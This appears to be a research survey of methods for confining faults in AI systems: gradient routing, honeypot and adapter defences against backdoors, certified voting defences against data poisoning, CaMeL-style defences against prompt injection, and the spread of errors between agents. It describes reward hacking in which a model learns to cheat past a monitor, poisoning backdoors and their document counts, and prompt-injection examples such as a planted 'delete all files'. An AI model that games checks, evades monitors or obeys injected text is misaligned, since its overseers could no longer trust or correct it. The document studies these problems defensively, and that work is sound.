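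One explanation, which *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) attributes to earlier work, is that a broad change is easier for a model to learn than a narrow one. A model that writes insecure code but otherwise behaves well has to learn both the habit and where it doesn't apply. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that the directions in internal activity associated with the misbehaviour are similar across separately trained misaligned models.

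Models differ greatly in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of the training. If a model misbehaves at a rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score is

(r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, scores 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, with no clear relation to size. Ministral also lost almost seven points on ability tests, so some of its score may reflect a general loss of ability. Qwen may have scored so low because the adapters used for fine-tuning couldn't change how 48 of its 64 layers pass information between tokens. If so, restricting which weights could change also limited what the model learned.

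Ordinary remedies can hide emergent misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. On the standard test questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. But when the prompt also told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% for a mixture with only 20% insecure code. In effect, the training had accidentally created a backdoor, and some models still had it after further training on 10,000 harmless conversations.

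### How gradient routing works

During training, a network adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the error would change if the weight increased slightly. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these adjustments, depending on the training example. To remove something unwanted from a model, a developer would:

1. Label some examples of it in the training data.
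2. Reserve a region of the network, such as a few extra neurons in each layer.
3. Train the network, but let the labelled examples change only the region.
4. Ablate the region, and briefly retrain the rest if necessary.

In the simplest version, if θ_F stands for the weights in the region and θ_R for all the others, each example changes them as follows:

θ_F ← θ_F − η ∂L/∂θ_F

θ_R ← θ_R − η m ∂L/∂θ_R

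Here L is the error on the example and η is the learning rate, which scales each adjustment. The mask m is 0 for a labelled example and 1 for any other. Suppose η is 0.1 and the gradient is 0.5 for a weight in the region and 0.3 for a weight outside it. A labelled example lowers the first weight by 0.05 and leaves the second unchanged, while an unlabelled example also lowers the second by 0.03.

The mask restricts only what the network learns, so the region can still affect every later layer until someone ablates it. Gradient routing aims to localise a fault so that it can be removed, but it doesn't isolate the fault before then.

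### Catching the examples that nobody labelled

Gradient routing is mainly useful if it also deals with bad examples that the developer fails to label, since a developer who could label them all could delete them instead. Cloud and colleagues found signs that it does, and named the effect absorption. Once the region has learned from the labelled examples, it also becomes active on similar unlabelled ones and helps to predict them, which leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

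Suppose the model has to raise a word's score by 10 points to predict it in an unlabelled biology article. If the region already supplies 8 of those points, the model has only 2 left to learn. The region may also learn most of those 2, because its neurons are already active on biology.

In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, training restricted only the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream, but that coordinate also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

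In another experiment, the researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of stories that mentioned forests or trees. When some of these stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than deleting the labelled stories from the training data did. However, the model also got worse at other stories, and more so as they routed more data.

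The same experiment included a more strictly modular design, in which one sub-network handled labelled forest stories, another handled everything else, and only one ran at a time. This design failed whenever labels were missing, because the forest sub-network was switched off for unlabelled forest stories and couldn't learn from them. A region evidently has to be active during the network's ordinary processing to learn from examples the labels miss, so stricter separation during training can make a fault harder to remove later.

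Training separated virology from general ability less cleanly in a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Ablating those neurons raised the model's error by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational web pages, so they must have contributed a lot to the model's general performance. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and two virology examples, which left its error 0.18 above the original level on virology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

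### Removing biology from a language model

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces Selective Gradient Masking, a version of the 2024 method. The earlier method blocked the training signal partway through the network, which disturbed learning elsewhere and still let labelled examples change some weights outside the region. The new method calculates every gradient normally, then discards those for weights outside the region, as in the formulas above. It also switches the region off for some examples known to be harmless, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it.

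Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons for biology. An automatic classifier labelled the articles by subject, so some biology remained in articles with other labels. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (the weak filter) and another without biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental articles (the strict filter).

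The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to match each of these models. Higher figures are better for biology and worse for everything else.

| Subject | Weak filter | Strict filter | Gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

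Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and did less damage to related subjects than the strict filter. It was the only method that made the model worse at general subjects. The filtered models improved at those subjects because other articles replaced the deleted ones in their training data.

Given these figures, many developers would choose the weak filter, which removed nearly as much biology knowledge with much smaller drawbacks. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might look practical here, but argue that large models could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

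Researchers tested the effect of missed examples by training smaller models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted skill. In one run, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removable part was ablated, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, equivalent to about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish leaking into the rest of the network. With a filter, all 144 million tokens would have counted as leaked.

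Larger models leaked less, but the largest in this comparison had only 64 million parameters. Spanish is also much easier to tell apart from English than dangerous biology is from medicine. The removal weakened the model's English to the level of a filtered model whose training stopped about 80% of the way through.

Removal is of little use if someone can quickly reverse it. Shilov and colleagues retrained their Wikipedia models on a mixture that was half biology, and counted the steps until each model matched an ordinary one on biology. Recovery took 50 steps after a standard method for removing knowledge from a finished model, 325 after the weak filter, and 350 after either masking or the strict filter. The slower recovery is good evidence that most of the knowledge was gone and not just suppressed, though a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

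Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They gave virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp separate removable modules. Several modules could run together without interfering with each other, whereas using several adapters together generally made the model worse.

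Another experiment used an 800-million-parameter model with labels on only half the training data. After the modules for certain subjects were ablated, the model was about as good at those subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data. Ablation clearly removed more than filtering did, but the removal was far from complete, even if much of what remained was general language skill.

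### Confining a model's cheating

Biology articles are fairly easy to recognise, but bad behaviour may be designed to escape notice. The closest test so far is *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Reward hacking arises in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score.

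Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model also returned the program that checked its answer, so it could cheat by changing the check. An automatic monitor caught one way of cheating but missed others. Training lowered the model's score when the monitor caught it cheating, and the model learned to cheat in a way the monitor missed, on about 26% of attempts.

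They then added two adapters. Attempts that the monitor flagged trained only the "forget" adapter, while all other attempts trained both. The model had no reason to evade the monitor, because getting caught didn't lower its score. Before ablation, it cheated in the detectable way on up to 38% of attempts. Without the forget adapter, it cheated on 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before this training, and it solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles in a version where cheating was impossible. The routing helped reduce cheating, since ablating one adapter still left cheating at about 22% when both had learned from every attempt.

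This experiment provides little evidence about absorption because the undetectable kinds of cheating never became common. The model was already getting the maximum score through detectable cheating, so other kinds could not raise its score. In some experiments with a much smaller model, undetectable cheating did occur throughout training, and removing the forget adapter still suppressed it.

Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak. Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text changed the reserved region much more than English text did, but Ward and colleagues did not see as clear a separation between their adapters.

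They also trained Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which involved cheating. Only a fifth of the cheating attempts were labelled. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat, it did so on none of 99 tasks. The original model cheated on about 30%, and so did a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that prompt, models trained with most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, too few to show which method worked best. Each method had only one training run.

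### Honeypots for backdoors

A developer with poisoned training data usually doesn't know which examples are poisoned. Defences from 2022 and 2023 didn't require this knowledge because they made the backdoor easy to learn in a removable part of the network. *Trap and Replace* (2022) trained an image classifier to reconstruct its input images as well as classify them. This extra task kept most of the network largely free of the backdoor, which was concentrated in a small sub-network that the defender could replace.

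In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built a similar defence for language models that classify text. They found that a model's lower layers contain enough information to recognise a trigger but not enough to judge, say, whether a film review is positive. They therefore attached a small classifier, the honeypot, to a lower layer. The honeypot quickly learned the poisoned examples but hardly learned the real task.

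The main classifier then used the honeypot to decide which examples to learn from. For each example x, Tang and colleagues calculated

W(x) = honeypot's loss on x / main classifier's recent average loss,

where the loss measures how wrong a prediction is. Suppose the main classifier's average loss is 0.5. If the honeypot's loss is 0.1 on a poisoned review and 0.6 on a clean one, the ratios are 0.2 and 1.2. With a threshold of 1, the main classifier learns from the clean review and largely ignores the poisoned one. After training, the defender discards the honeypot.

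For triggers based on writing style or sentence structure, this lowered attack success to about 20%, from about 60% with the best earlier defence. The honeypot works without labels, but only if triggers are easier to learn than the task. Very easy clean examples could also get too little weight.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the same idea against bad behaviour in general. They first train an adapter to misbehave, using separate data. They then freeze it and attach it to the model while a second adapter learns from data that contains both wanted and unwanted behaviour. Because the frozen adapter already supplies the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. They remove the frozen adapter after training. When they used a frozen adapter with random weights instead, the second adapter learned the bad behaviour about as much as it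 would have with no protection.

An earlier technique, inoculation prompting, instructs the model to misbehave during training and leaves the instruction out afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues found that this can create triggers, including prompts that mean the opposite of the original instruction. Riché and colleagues looked for such triggers in three experiments and found none from their basic adapter, perhaps because what the bad behaviour depended on was gone. But the basic adapter also reduced the model's learning of the wanted behaviour, and variants that preserved more of the wanted behaviour brought back some triggers.

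### Where confinement can fail

Gradient routing depends on labelled examples resembling unlabelled ones. If a monitor catches only crude cheating, the forget adapter may learn nothing that helps it absorb subtle cheating, and the rest of the model would then learn to cheat subtly. Ward and colleagues list this as one way their method can fail.

Wanted and unwanted skills may also overlap. Finding a security flaw takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it. If the shared knowledge ends up in the removable region, ablation damages the useful skill, and if it stays outside, much of the dangerous skill survives ablation. Roland and colleagues accept that such skills may be impossible to separate cleanly with any method.

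The rest of the network can also keep or regain what the region was supposed to hold. Ablation removes only what the region learned, so any bad habit the model already had remains. On a different set of programming problems, removing Ward and colleagues' forget adapter reduced cheating from about 40% to 10%, close to the original model's 11.5%. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

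These results don't show that gradient routing would remove a hidden backdoor. Researchers knew to check for biology, Spanish or cheating after the ablation, but they wouldn't know what to look for with a dormant backdoor. Researchers have tested honeypots against backdoors whose poisoned examples weren't labelled as poisoned, but in text and image classifiers, not in large models that write free text. A more direct test of gradient routing would be to plant several backdoors with unrelated triggers, label examples of only some of them, and check whether ablating the region also disables the others.

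## When can containment be proved?

Researchers can test honeypots and gradient routing only against backdoors that they plant themselves, but a mathematical proof can also cover attacks that nobody has tried. The useful proofs hold whatever output a corrupted part produces. They rely on limits to how many parts an attack can reach or what a corrupted part can do, rather than on a low gain, which is hard to guarantee for a transformer.

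### Giving each model its own data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, protect an image classifier against poisoned training data by dividing the data among many models:

1. Calculate a number from each training example with a fixed rule, called a hash function. For images, they added up the pixel values.
2. Divide the number by k, the number of models, and use the remainder to put the example in one of k sets.
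3. Train one model on each set.
4. Let all k models vote on each new image. If two classes tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The hash must depend only on the example. If a developer assigned examples to the sets in rotation, an attacker could insert one example at the front and move all the later ones to different sets, which would change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sorted the examples in each set and fixed the random numbers used in training.

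For a given image, let n₁ be the number of votes for the winning class. Take the votes for each other class, add one if that class would beat the winner in a tie, and let n₂ be the highest of these totals. The answer cannot change if the attacker inserts or deletes at most

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂) / 2⌋

training examples, where the brackets mean rounding down.

The proof is that each insertion or deletion changes one set and therefore at most one vote, which reduces the winner's lead over any rival by at most 2. After ρ changes, the lead is still at least n₁ − n₂ − 2ρ, which is never negative, so the winner still wins.

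Suppose 50 models vote 38 to 9, with three votes for other classes. After 14 insertions or deletions, the vote is at worst 24 to 23, so the answer stays the same. A fifteenth could make it 23 to 24 and change the answer. Editing an existing example counts as a deletion plus an insertion, because the edited version may land in a different set, so the answer is guaranteed to stay the same for only seven edits.

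The certificate guarantees that the answer is the same as it would have been without the poison, even if that answer is wrong. It also applies to images that contain a backdoor trigger, but only if the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data, as Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*. The most durable triggers in the model-merging experiments would fail this condition, because they exploited weaknesses that clean models already had.

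### The cost in accuracy

Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits, traffic signs and small photographs of ten kinds of object. The third column of the table shows how many insertions or deletions the vote provably withstands on at least half of the test images, counting only images that it classifies correctly.

| Images | Models | Changes withstood | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
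|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Digits | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 4 | 55.9% | 35.6% |
| Photographs | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| Photographs | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |

The results for digits are impressive, since 448 examples are about 0.7% of the training set. For photographs, nine examples are less than 0.02%.

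The largest possible certificate is half the number of models, so adding models can strengthen the guarantee. But each model then learns from less data and makes more mistakes, which narrows the winning margins. On photographs, a vote of 250 models withstood fewer changes on the typical image than a vote of 50, but it stayed correct on more images under large attacks. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) report in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that 34% of the photographs were still certifiably correct after 20 changes with 250 models, compared with 19% with 50.

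Voting lowers accuracy more when the task is hard. Wang and Feizi used 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single model was 52.5% accurate, compared with 35.9% for three voting models and 18.3% for sixteen. Even a unanimous vote of three can guarantee safety against only one insertion or deletion, which is little protection for a loss of almost 17 points. The voting models also had narrower layers than the single model, but halving the single model's width lowered its accuracy by less than two points, so the smaller training sets probably explain most of the loss.

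Wang, Levine and Feizi obtained stronger guarantees without losing accuracy. Their method, Finite Aggregation, cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models. Each model still learns from the same amount of data, but there are many more models. This helps because the original proof assumes that every poisoned example moves a vote from the winner to the rival. Suppose a piece goes to four models, three of which vote for the winner and one for the rival. Poisoning the piece can reduce the winner's lead by at most 6 votes instead of 8, because the fourth model already votes for the rival.

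On photographs, this raised the share that was certifiably correct after ten changes from 46.4% to 50.3%, but it required 1,600 models instead of 50. The largest gain in any of the tests was 4.8 percentage points.

### How many poisoned documents could a vote withstand?

Language models learn from far more text than anyone can check, so how much of that text an attacker must control matters. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them write gibberish after a trigger (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The backdoor worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100, even though the largest models learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

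If the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor is roughly constant, adding clean text won't protect a single model, but dividing the text among separate models might help. I inferred the following estimate from the two sets of results, and neither team tested it. If a company divides its text among 50 models and an attacker needs 250 documents to plant a backdoor in each, the attacker would need 26 × 250 = 6,500 documents to win a majority of the votes.

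To succeed with so few documents, the attacker would have to steer them into the right sets. If they landed at random, it would take about 12,500 for half of the sets to get 250 or more each. The attacker may not need a majority, though. If the vote is 38 to 9 and the attacker wants the runner-up to win, 15 models are enough, which would take about 3,750 well-placed documents.

Dividing the text would therefore make the attack much harder but probably not impossible. At the average document length in the experiments, 6,500 documents would contain about 11 million tokens, or 0.004% of the largest model's training text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

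The figure of 250 may not apply to other backdoors. Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and they suggest that more complex behaviour might need more documents. In Wang and Feizi's image experiments, success depended heavily on the trigger. Two of their attacks on a set of 16 models far exceeded the certificate's limit of eight changes. With a large black square as the trigger, an attack using 384 poisoned images succeeded 97% of the time, about as often as against a single model. With one black pixel as the trigger, an attack using 3,843 poisoned images succeeded only 2% of the time, compared with 81% against a single model.

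Voting also suits classification better than writing text. Fifty classifiers can vote on whether an email is spam, but fifty chatbots will rarely write the same paragraph, so a company would need another way to combine their answers. Each chatbot would also be trained on only a fiftieth of the text.

### Limiting what each part can see in an input

The same reasoning applies to attacks on a single input if each part of the system receives only a little of it. Levine and Feizi describe their earlier defence against adversarial stickers, which an attacker places on an object to fool a vision system. The defence divides the image into regions and bases each vote on a single region.

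For example, suppose an image is 32 pixels wide and each vote depends on a vertical strip 4 pixels wide. One strip starts at each column, and strips that reach the right edge continue from the left. A sticker 5 pixels wide touches at most 8 of the 32 strips. Switching those 8 votes reduces the winner's lead by at most 16, so a result of 25 to 7 is safe whatever the sticker looks like.

PatchGuard, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2021, uses this idea inside a single network. In an ordinary deep image network, many of the later units respond to most of the picture, so one sticker can affect them all. PatchGuard uses units that each respond to a small patch, so a sticker can corrupt only the features whose patches overlap it. But the network adds up the features' values instead of giving each feature one equal vote, so a corrupted feature with a huge value could still outweigh all the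 others. PatchGuard therefore also masks small areas with suspiciously strong evidence for a class.

RobustRAG, published in 2024, applies the idea to language models that look up documents before they answer. A model normally reads all the documents together, so a malicious one can change how the model interprets the rest. RobustRAG has the model answer from each document separately and then combines the answers. If seven documents lead to one answer and two to another, an attacker who replaces two documents can at worst make the count 5 to 4.

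The drawback is that some questions require several documents. If one document names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither is enough on its own to answer where the film's director was born. A false claim that most of the documents repeat will also have the highest count, just as a faint perturbation across a whole image reaches every strip.

### Ordinary code around a language model

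Agents need a different kind of guarantee, because they take actions as well as giving answers. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that the agent reads, and the agent obeys them. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, limits what such instructions can do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how its parts work:

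- A planning model reads the user's request but no outside text, and writes a program that sets out the steps to take.
- A quarantined model extracts information from outside text but has no access to tools.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.
- Policies, also ordinary code, use these records to allow or block each use of a tool.

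Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a team chat and send him the time of a meeting. The planning model writes a program that reads the chat, uses the quarantined model to extract the address and sends the message. If an attacker has posted "delete all files" in the chat, the agent won't delete any files, because the planning model never reads the post and the quarantined model can't delete anything.

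The attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. A policy against sending messages to addresses found in untrusted text would keep the message from reaching that address, but it would also block the user's request, because Bob's real address comes from the same chat.

Control-flow integrity means that outside text can influence which branch of the program runs but can't add a branch that the planning model didn't write. This follows from the design as long as the interpreter works correctly. However, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) note in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's tracking has not been proved sound, and they found gaps in it. For example, the interpreter could miss information that a program revealed by skipping a step.

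One small programming language for agents comes with a guarantee for every program written in it, and a computer has checked the proof. Roughly, if two runs differ only in their untrusted inputs, the results marked as trusted have the same probabilities in both, except that one run might not finish. The same holds for secret inputs and public results. Programs can make explicit exceptions, and a second theorem limits what those exceptions weaken.

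### Task success under these guarantees

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests, while keeping "comparable task performance". Garby and colleagues got a less favourable result when they reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack.

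| System | With GPT-5.2 | With MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Garby and colleagues' agent | 75.0% | 64.6% |

With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points or more, but turning on the policies clearly made many tasks impossible. Garby and colleagues' agent avoided most of this loss, partly by letting the planning model approve particular uses of untrusted data before the agent had read any of it.

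These approvals also allowed the only two successful attacks on their agent, out of 1,296 attempts. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file requested, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Tracking where data comes from can't solve this problem, because the user asked the agent to trust the file. Without approvals, the agent blocked the attack, but its task completion rate was 10 to 13 percentage points lower with the two models tested.

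The planning model can also undermine the separation by writing a bad program. When the user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions, the planning model sometimes wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off. Control-flow integrity technically held, since the attacker didn't add any branches.

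CaMeL can lower performance even without policies. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that required several agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write the whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can try something else after an unexpected result, but CaMeL can only follow branches that the planning model anticipated.

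CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters because it has to generate long programs, according to *ToolFence* (2026), which presents a rival defence. CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express rules about a whole run, such as that every security incident must eventually be resolved or passed to a specialist. Nikolaou and colleagues add a step that checks the program against such rules before it runs.

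### Guarantees can fail when agents work together

A system can be insecure even if CaMeL protects every agent in it. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three protected agents. One read a database, one sent messages, and a coordinator assigned tasks to the other two. When the coordinator included text from the database in its request to the messaging agent, that agent treated the whole request as instructions from a trusted user. Instructions an attacker had planted in the database therefore reached a planning model.

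The researchers proved that this problem is almost unavoidable. If a system has at least two such agents in a hierarchy and any of its tools returns untrusted data, some request will let that data influence an agent's program. The proof assumes only that users can ask for ordinary combinations of steps, such as fetching something and passing it on.

Their solution is to send instructions and data through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains the output of a tool, and the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. This restores control-flow integrity for the whole system if the interpreter tracks data correctly. However, their version inherits some of the gaps that Garby and colleagues found.

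In tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and never with the separate channels. The proof is stronger evidence than the tests, because GPT-5.5, one of the five models tested, resisted every attack without protection. This suggests that some of the attacks were weak. The separate channels lowered success on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

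### Flaws that every part shares

In all these designs, the parts would be more useful if they had access to more information. A developer may therefore want to recover some of the lost performance by letting them share a component, but a fault in that component can then affect all of them.

Levine and Feizi tested this trade-off. In a second version of their method, the models share a component that turns images into useful features. This component learns from all the training images without their labels, and each model then learns from the labels in its own set. With 50 models, accuracy on photographs rose from 70.2% to 90.9%, but the guarantee covers only attackers who change labels. An attacker who could change the images might corrupt the shared component, which would affect all 50 models' votes.

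A company that wanted 50 voting language models would also be tempted to fine-tune 50 copies of one base model, because that is much cheaper than training 50 models from scratch. But if the base model had a backdoor, all the copies might inherit it, and the attacker might again need only about 250 documents instead of thousands.

In CaMeL, the planning model is a possible source of shared faults. If it has a backdoor and the trigger appears in the user's own request, it may write a harmful program without any influence from outside text. Control-flow integrity doesn't protect against this, because the harmful steps were in the program from the start. The policies can still block some of them. Garby and colleagues' guarantee is stronger here because it holds even if an attacker fully controls the planning model. It requires that the program contain no approvals for untrusted data, and that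 the developers have labelled the data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

Models that share no components can still have a common-cause failure, in which they all fail together because their data contain the same mistake. If most of the photographs of wolves in a collection show snow, each of 50 models may learn to label any dog in the snow as a wolf. The vote on such a dog might be 50 to 0, and the certificate would then guarantee that inserting or deleting fewer than 25 training examples could not correct the error.

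## Do separate agents stop an error from spreading?

Models that only vote can make the same mistake, but they can't spread it to each other because they never see each other's answers. Agents in a team read each other's messages, code and notes, so one agent can correct another or mislead it. Each agent is a module, and each message channel or shared file is an interface. Whether a team stops an error from spreading depends on these interfaces and on how readily each agent accepts what it receives.

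### When does an error keep spreading?

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) adapts a model of infectious disease to follow one false claim through a team of agents. Each agent either has not received the claim, has received it but not repeated it, is repeating it as true, or has rejected it. An agent that has rejected the claim can later lose the correction and become vulnerable again.

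A claim that starts with one agent tends to spread if R is above 1 and to die out if R is below 1, where

R = q τ λ.

- The susceptibility q is the probability that an agent starts repeating the claim after receiving it.
- The exposure per link τ is the average number of times an agent passes the claim along one link before it stops repeating it.
- The largest eigenvalue λ measures how much the network can multiply a message. To find it, give every agent the number 1, then keep replacing each agent's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. In the long run, λ is the average factor by which the total grows per round.

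If every agent has the same number of links, λ equals that number. With a susceptibility of 1/3, an exposure of 0.12 and 20 links per agent, R is 0.8. One agent misleads 0.8 others on average, those mislead 0.64 more, and the claim dies out. With 30 links per agent, R is 1.2 and the claim spreads. The threshold in the two-module calculation arose for the same reason. Deviations kept growing once the modules passed on as much as they lost.

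Links are also useful because an agent can compare its answer with its neighbours'. Niu and colleagues work out an example with 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time. Each agent takes a majority vote among its own answer and its neighbours'. To be right 90% of the time, it needs 17 votes, which are its own and those from 16 links. With an exposure of 0.12, R is at least 0.12 × 16 = 1.92 times the susceptibility, so R is at least 1 once the susceptibility reaches about 0.52. Above that level, no network of 32 agents can be both accurate enough and safe. Rearranging the links doesn't help, because λ is never smaller than the average number of links per agent.

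With a susceptibility of 1/3, 16 to 24 links per agent satisfy both requirements. With a susceptibility of 1/6, even a network that links every agent to every other agent is safe. The example assumes that agents make mistakes independently. Language models usually don't, so a real team might need more links or might never reach 90%.

The threshold is also less sharp in practice than in the formula, since an outbreak can happen when R is below 1 and may still be unlikely when R is slightly above 1. In simulations with a susceptibility of 1/3, the claim reached at least seven of the 32 agents in 4.6% of runs with 16 links per agent (R = 0.64) and in 19.6% of runs with 30 links per agent (R = 1.2).

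### A fixed message budget

So far, every new link has carried as much traffic as the old ones. An agent might instead have a fixed budget that it divides among its neighbours. If the total exposure an agent can cause is b and it has k links, each link carries b/k, and

R = q × (b/k) × k = qb.

The number of links cancels out of R. With a budget of 1.8 and a susceptibility of 2/3, R is 1.2 whether each agent has 8 links or 30. Niu and colleagues prove that the number of links also cancels out when some agents have more links than others, provided that all agents are equally susceptible.

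A team can therefore connect more agents without raising the threshold risk, as long as no agent sends more in total. In the simulations, the share of runs that led to large outbreaks at that budget and susceptibility still ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%, depending on the number of links.

The researchers also ran a small test with six copies of the language model grok-4.3. They gave the agents 36 invented questions with two possible answers, planted a false answer in one agent and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. On average, 0.667 neighbours adopted it when each agent had 2 links, 1.333 with 4 links and 1.667 with 5. This was a third of the exposed neighbours in each case, so extra links did harm only by exposing more agents.

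That regularity comes from the design. Each agent had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, while every message from a misled neighbour was labelled 80% reliable. The model followed the higher number in all 420 decisions, so only the two agents with sources below 80% could be misled. When the researchers let the false answer spread as far as it could on 12 of the questions, it reached 20% of the other agents with 2 links and 33% with 4 or 5. It could not have gone further, because no other agent was susceptible. The test confirms that the mechanism works as described, but it doesn't measure how susceptible agents are when messages have no stated reliability.

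### Do more links help or harm?

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, made one of six GPT-3.5 agents give a wrong answer to a question that the team normally answered correctly. They started with a fully connected team and removed links until the agents formed a chain. The error changed the team's final answer most often when the team was fully connected, and their measure of the error's influence was up to 19% lower in the chain. That measure gives less weight to agents with many links, so the raw difference was probably larger.

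*ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) seems to point the other way. It tested 30 teams of randomly connected agents on finding valid chess moves. In each round, every agent had a set probability of giving a random answer. The researchers raised this probability from zero to one, and teams with more agents and more links kept more of their accuracy.

The two studies used different faults. In one, failing agents gave random answers for a single round. Those answers tend to disagree with each other, and a failed agent can recover in the next round by reading its neighbours' answers. More links give it more good answers to read. Shen and colleagues planted a specific error, and in that case more links give an agent more chances to be misled. If each misled neighbour has a 5% chance of persuading an agent, two such neighbours mislead it about 10% of the time and 16 mislead it about 56% of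 the time.

Both effects appeared in Shen and colleagues' tests. When they gave one agent the correct answer to a question that the team normally got wrong, that answer had 10.5% more influence in the full network than in the chain. Accuracy was highest at a moderate density, which allowed correct answers to spread without spreading every mistake.

A team's reliability also depends on whether its agents do the same work. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) notes that redundant copies can correct each other's errors, while agents with different subtasks provide no redundancy. Suppose five agents each make a mistake 5% of the time, independently. If they all answer the same question and take a majority vote, the result is wrong about 0.1% of the time. If each does a different part of a job and any mistake ruins the whole, the job fails about 23% of the time. The two teams would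 not be equally reliable even if their agents were connected in the same way.

### Faults at the hub

Two networks with almost the same number of links can have very different thresholds. A ring of 32 agents has 32 links and a largest eigenvalue of 2. A star, in which one hub agent connects to the other 31, has 31 links and a largest eigenvalue of √31, or about 5.6.

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu et al., 2026) tested hubs in software frameworks for building teams of agents. In two frameworks with a central supervisor, a false claim planted in the supervisor had an infection rate of 100%. When the claim was planted in an ordinary worker, the rate was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other, because the claim could reach the other workers only if the supervisor accepted it. In five of six frameworks, a false notice planted in the agent that started the work eventually reached every agent,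 including in some teams where other agents were assigned to review the work.

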